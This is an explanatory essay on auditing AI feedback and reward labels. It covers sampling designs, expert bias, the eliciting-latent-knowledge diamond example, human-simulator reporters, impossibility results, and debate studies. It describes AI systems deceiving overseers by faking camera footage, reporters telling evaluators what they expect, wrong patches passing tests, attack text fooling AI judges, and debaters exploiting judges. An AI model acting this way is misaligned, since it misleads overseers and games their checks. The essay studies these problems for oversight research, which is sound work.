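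Searching for faults deliberately is much more efficient than auditing answers at random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers searched for short pieces of text that make an AI judge accept wrong answers, and raised the false acceptance rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. In another study, a program found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the software tests for 18.4% of the coding tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it kept trying. A random audit of ordinary answers might never have included any of these cases.

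But the results of a search don't show how common a fault is. If testers find 40 faults in 200 attempts, that doesn't mean the error rate is 20%, because they chose where to look. In the study of AI judges, more realistic additions to the answers produced false acceptance rates of at most 58%. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the testers may have looked for the wrong thing.

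A developer can combine the two approaches by giving suspicious answers a higher but known chance of audit. High-scoring answers are a sensible target, because training moves the policy towards them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are faulty, and 80 of those are among the 1,000 with the highest rewards. The developer can audit 500 answers at random, or take 250 from the top 1,000 (a chance of 1 in 4) and 250 from the other 99,000 (1 in 396):

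| | 500 at random | 250 from the top, 250 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding no faulty answer | 61% | Almost 0% |
| Average estimate of faulty answers | 100 | 100 |
| Typical random error | 141 | 90 |

Both estimates are unbiased, and the targeted design is almost certain to find the fault. It still measures the fault's frequency poorly, because each faulty answer sampled from outside the top 1,000 counts as 396. Targeting can also make the fault harder to find. If none of the faulty answers had high rewards, the chance of missing them all would rise to 78%.

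An item's chance of review can depend on more than reward. Chew and Williams's design sends disputed items to experts more often, and it can also base the chance of review on who the raters were or on a software uncertainty score.

The estimate can include faults that testers find by hand, if they come from the original list of answers. The developer counts each of these faults once and draws a random sample from the answers the testers didn't examine. Faults that testers provoke with their own prompts are outside the list and can't enter the estimate, but they help the developer see what to look for. Software can then mark similar answers across the whole list, as the stain marked rare bone cells, so that the developer can sample them more often. The developer still audits unmarked answers with a small probability, in case the software misses some faults.

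## When no one can supply a reliable reference label

Random audits, audited losses and targeted sampling all depend on the recognition condition, which here means that someone gives the selected answers correct labels.

### When experts share the raters' mistakes

In the earlier audit, which lowered the estimated share of correct answers from 70% to 58%, the experts recognised every mistake the raters had made. If they fall for some of the same mistakes, they overturn fewer verdicts:

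| Raters' mistakes that the experts recognise | Estimated share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 54% to 62% |
| Half | 64% | 61% to 67% |
| None | 70% | 70% to 70% |

The width of the interval around the corrected estimate depends on how much experts and raters disagree. As experts share more of the raters' mistakes, the interval narrows even though the estimate gets worse. If experts make exactly the same mistakes as raters, they never overrule them, and the audit leaves the wrong figure unchanged with an apparent error of zero. On average, the corrected estimate equals the truth plus the experts' bias, which a larger audit doesn't reduce. The correction assumes that the experts' labels are true, as Chew and Williams state openly. For subjective tasks, they define the truth as the label their adjudication procedure would assign.

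A developer's options depend on why reliable labels are missing. The labels may cost too much, people may be unable to tell which answer is correct, or the question may be about values.

### Labels that cost too much

An audit works best when a more careful look would reveal the truth. Biologists could check the hand-drawn nuclei this way because a tag on the nuclear envelope showed where each nucleus ended.

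Fact-checking is often similar. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) obtained reference labels from high-quality raters for 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers. Ordinary online raters matched the reference 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote matched it 80.6%. A developer could pay for the better raters on a random sample and use their labels to correct the rest.

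The developer can test whether more effort would improve the reference by giving experts more time or better tools on a random part of the audit. If their verdicts change, some of the original labels were wrong. If nothing changes, the experts may be right, or they may be unable to see the mistake however long they look.

### Truths that people can't see

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video people like. Some sequences protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. The videos look the same, so even more careful viewers could not tell whether the diamond was safe.

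To predict the video correctly, however, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera will show a fake. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a model to report such facts. Developers can add a "reporter" to the model, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on easy cases where people know what happened. Two very different reporters would do well:

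- The direct translator finds what the model has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If people label 1,000 easy cases correctly, both reporters match all 1,000 labels, so the labels don't favour the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel ten of those cases in a predictable way, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels but the direct translator matches only 990, so training favours the simulator. When a thief later fools the camera, the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. A random audit doesn't help, because the experts who label the sampled videos can't see the theft either.

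Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on adding more cameras, because a capable enough AI might fool all of them. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from one's own AI.

Another proposal is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose an action gives the AI a 49% chance of faking the video and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, but people don't know that the action is connected to faking. The camera then shows a diamond about half the time. A person who sees it thinks faking and real protection are equally likely, so the human simulator reports each about 25% of the time and almost never both together. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, and its two answers are unrelated. Penalising the negative correlation between the simulator's answers would favour the translator. But a dishonest reporter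 could start from the human's conclusions and adjust them until the correlation disappears.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest proposal to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the camera shows the same thing in both, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both. However, a reporter might still earn this reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason.

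Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry into theorems. They call an agent robustly capable if it behaves optimally however the circumstances change, and they prove two results:

1. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the answers the evaluator would give, not the ones it believes.
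2. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, training may still produce such an agent, provided that the evaluator would err in some situation outside training and that the training method doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another.

The first result is a stricter version of the earlier finding that the best predictor includes the raters' bias. The second shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't show how often dishonest agents would result. Real models aren't optimal in every situation, and the theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings or happen to favour honest answers.

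*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use such a tendency. Developers train the model to answer for evaluators of varying quality, then ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. This might work, because models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found signals related to truth in models' internal activity. But on questions that no available evaluator can judge, nobody can check whether the model has extrapolated to the ideal evaluator or merely to a slightly better version of the flawed ones.

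### Questions of value

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should give a frightened patient a blunt prognosis. A panel of doctors might approve of 70% of such answers and a panel of patients 45%. A good audit could estimate either figure to within a few percentage points, but no statistical method can determine which panel to use. The reference label comes from a procedure that someone chose, so people can fairly ask who chose it, whom it left out and whether those affected can object.

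*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives. Its researchers had 468 online workers assess 900 answers, with about five workers per answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, individual workers agreed with the average of the others at 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average at 0.58. The researchers took this as support for using AI judges, and when they reviewed cases where o3 and the workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They also wrote that crowdworkers "are not a source of ground truth". The crowd, the model and the researchers are all possible references, and the agreement scores can't show which is the right one.

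Jain and colleagues argue that people will always be needed here, because they are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. This is true if a preference is whatever a person chooses. But people sometimes regret what they choose, and then someone has to decide which choices were mistakes.

### Why choices don't separate preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer who sees only a person's choices can't determine what that person values. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each option to that person, and a planner, which turns those values into choices.

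Suppose someone picks cake over fruit every evening. Many combinations of reward and planner fit:

| Value of cake | Value of fruit | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the more valuable option |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the less valuable option |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the values |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the more valuable option unless cake is in sight |

More observation does not settle what the person values. If the person takes fruit whenever the cake is out of sight, that behaviour fits the last row, but it also fits someone who values cake only when it is in sight and chooses perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because each one is compatible with the behaviour given a suitable planner. An AI that serves the wrong reward could do a great deal of harm. Whatever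 it does, its loss under some compatible reward is at least half the largest possible loss.

Preferring the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help here. We can measure the simplicity of a combination of values and a way of choosing by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any combination that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The combination "values nothing, and behaves like this" adds almost nothing to that description, so it is close to the shortest possible. A realistic account is longer because it also has to specify which parts of the behaviour come from wants and which from biases. Reversing both the values and the way of choosing takes only a few extra symbols, so a person's preferences and their exact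 opposite are about equally simple.

The same ambiguity affects reward models. In the earlier example, raters treated a flattering answer as worth 1.3. Their choices reveal only this total, so we can't tell whether they value the answer at 0.5 and overrate it by 0.8, or value it at 1.3 and make no mistake.

One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language, and the realistic account would be the shortest in a contrived language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that it wouldn't be the shortest in a reasonable one. Others have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred preferences and biases together. This works if people err in the assumed way, so it is assumption-based, like Abercrombie's correction. A third reply treats apparent irrationality as the best use of limited mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be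 extremely difficult in practice, and it also assumes that people's goals roughly match what evolution selects for.

The most promising reply is to accept the theorem and add assumptions about values that observation can't supply. People constantly judge each other to be irrational and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A developer could write down a few of them, for example that a choice someone makes calmly and with full information reflects their preferences better than one made in a hurry. Auditors make a similar assumption when they treat the adjudicator's verdict as the answer the rater should have given. Evidence about the world can support that assumption for factual questions, but for questions about values, people have to agree to it.

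### Checks that rely less on a reviewer's eye

Some answers that nobody can judge today become easy to judge later. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, one degree from its calculated position. Developers can likewise check forecasts, diagnoses and software repairs once they see what happened. But training usually can't wait for the outcome, and some outcomes never arrive. If developers learn whether a diagnosis was right only when the patient comes back, the inclusion probabilities are again unknown. An AI that controls the records could also change what people see later, as it could with the diamond.

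Formal proofs and automatic tests give an answer at once. If software verifies a proof that a program meets its specification, no one has to read the program, but someone still has to write the right specification. If the specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The recognition condition now applies to the specification, which is often short enough for several people to study closely, though few people could write one that defines a tactful reply.

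A developer can also test the reviewers by planting known errors in the answers they check. Suppose reviewers find 90 of 100 planted errors, along with 45 that the model made. If they find the model's errors as easily as planted ones, the model made about 50. If they find only 30% of the model's errors, it made 150. Like a correction formula, this estimate depends on an assumption about the things counted. Planting errors in randomly chosen answers doesn't remove the assumption, because the planted errors may still be easier to find, and they can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of. The test is most useful when reviewers do badly, because a developer who sees them miss 40 of 100 simple planted errors knows not to rely on them.

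Methods with different weaknesses can also check each other, as the isotropic fractionator and stereology did for cell counts. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority vote. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This works only if the AI's confidence is lower where it tends to be wrong. It doesn't correct mistakes that the AI makes confidently or mistakes that the AI and people share.

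### What happens when AI helps people judge

In the next part of the study, Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the low-confidence sentences. The table shows how often individual raters were right, depending on whether the AI's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
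| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The AI's verdicts helped people when the verdicts were right and misled them when the verdicts were wrong. The evidence alone also helped when the AI was right, but did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The combined system reached 91.3% with a majority vote of raters who had seen the evidence.

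When the researchers went back to the same pool of raters, now more practised, the evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Unassisted accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no assistance.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, that they couldn't answer themselves. They told participants that an AI's answers to these questions were right most of the time but not always. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who accepted all its answers would score 75%.

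In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. The half who had first read arguments for both answers did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong, but not significantly better overall.

The second study gave people much more time, with 106 freelancers each answering 48 questions and spending about 20 minutes on online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also saw its suggestions about what to look up. Those with the suggestions scored 73% and the others 74%. Among the 67 people in the first wave, the suggestions significantly lowered scores (72% against 74%), but this didn't happen in the second wave, which had different instructions and pay. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's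 answers, even the wrong ones.

In an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that participants did well partly by answering what they already knew and trusting the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others. This strategy scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 82.5% without the person detecting any of the model's errors. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same strategy beats it by only 1.5 points, so the advantage shrinks as models improve.

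Assistance also worked well in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), which tested an assistant for reviewing court cases in which one party hasn't responded. Reviewers check whether the paperwork meets a list of requirements, such as proof that a debt passed to the company now claiming it. In 204 paired comparisons, the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88%, and cut review time by 24% to 34%. It pointed reviewers to passages in the documents, which they could read for themselves. The same kind of evidence helped Jain and colleagues' raters, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had to judge arguments in fields they didn't know.

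### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which would let a judge reach the right answer even if the judge could not find it alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, then chose again after reading the arguments. About half started with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of up to 100 words each. In a comparison condition, a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which could be the false one.

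| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the advantage over a single adviser is less certain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had about 90 people and the other group about 80, so the 9-point gap between their final scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The debate group also started below 50%, and people who are guessing tend to score closer to 50% on a second try. Even with debate, people were wrong 42% of the time, so their judgements would make poor reference labels. Filtering by confidence helped somewhat. When Carro and colleagues kept only the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right.

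Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When they were given no prior belief, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. Discussion among copies of one model also led judges astray, which is a concern for adjudication panels. In panels of three copies, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, although for panels of three the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

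Debaters can also learn to manipulate the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training models by debate, with an AI as the judge, helped only when the researchers restricted the debaters. The researchers think that debaters otherwise exploit the judge by default. Limiting the length of arguments prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers add that the results may differ for questions of value.

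All these experiments needed questions with known answers so that the results could be scored. They therefore show how well people judge questions whose answers are known to someone else, but not how well they judge when nobody knows the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games in which the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system grew stronger, although debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and that system.

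### Two views of the comparison with cell counting

Cell counting is a useful comparison because stereologists separated choosing what to look at from recognising it, and solved the first problem with random sampling. Developers can adopt that solution almost unchanged and put their remaining effort into the quality of the reference, which is where the difficulty lies. The dispute over calibration also shows why developers should check even an unbiased design against known answers before trusting it.

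One objection to the comparison with cell counting is that it makes AI feedback look more tractable than it is. A neuron exists whether or not anyone counts it, but for questions of value, the people who define the reference partly create what they measure. *How to Build Less Biased Algorithms*, a response in Issues in Science and Technology to an essay by Florian Jaton, argues more broadly that an algorithm's measured accuracy is always a product of the choices people made in building the reference, not an objective measure of how it will perform. This claim is too strong for questions like whether a program runs, but it fits questions like whether a reply is respectful.

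Counting also leaves neurons as easy to recognise as before, so an observer who overlooks one in ten will overlook about the same share next time. When a model is trained on reviewers' labels, the share they overlook can grow, because training removes the faults they see. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 100 faults, reviewers see 90, and training on their labels removes 81 of those. Reviewers can see only 9 of the 19 faults left, so they now catch 47% instead of 90%, although they are as careful as before. They would report that faults fell by 90%, when the real fall was 81%. If the hidden faults also earn higher scores, training makes them more common, and the total can rise while the reviewers' count goes on falling.

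This second objection is more serious because it applies even when everyone agrees on the right answer. Repeated random audits keep the sample up to date with the model, but they can't stop training from favouring whatever the auditors miss. The comparison with cell counting is therefore more useful for measuring a finished model than for training one.
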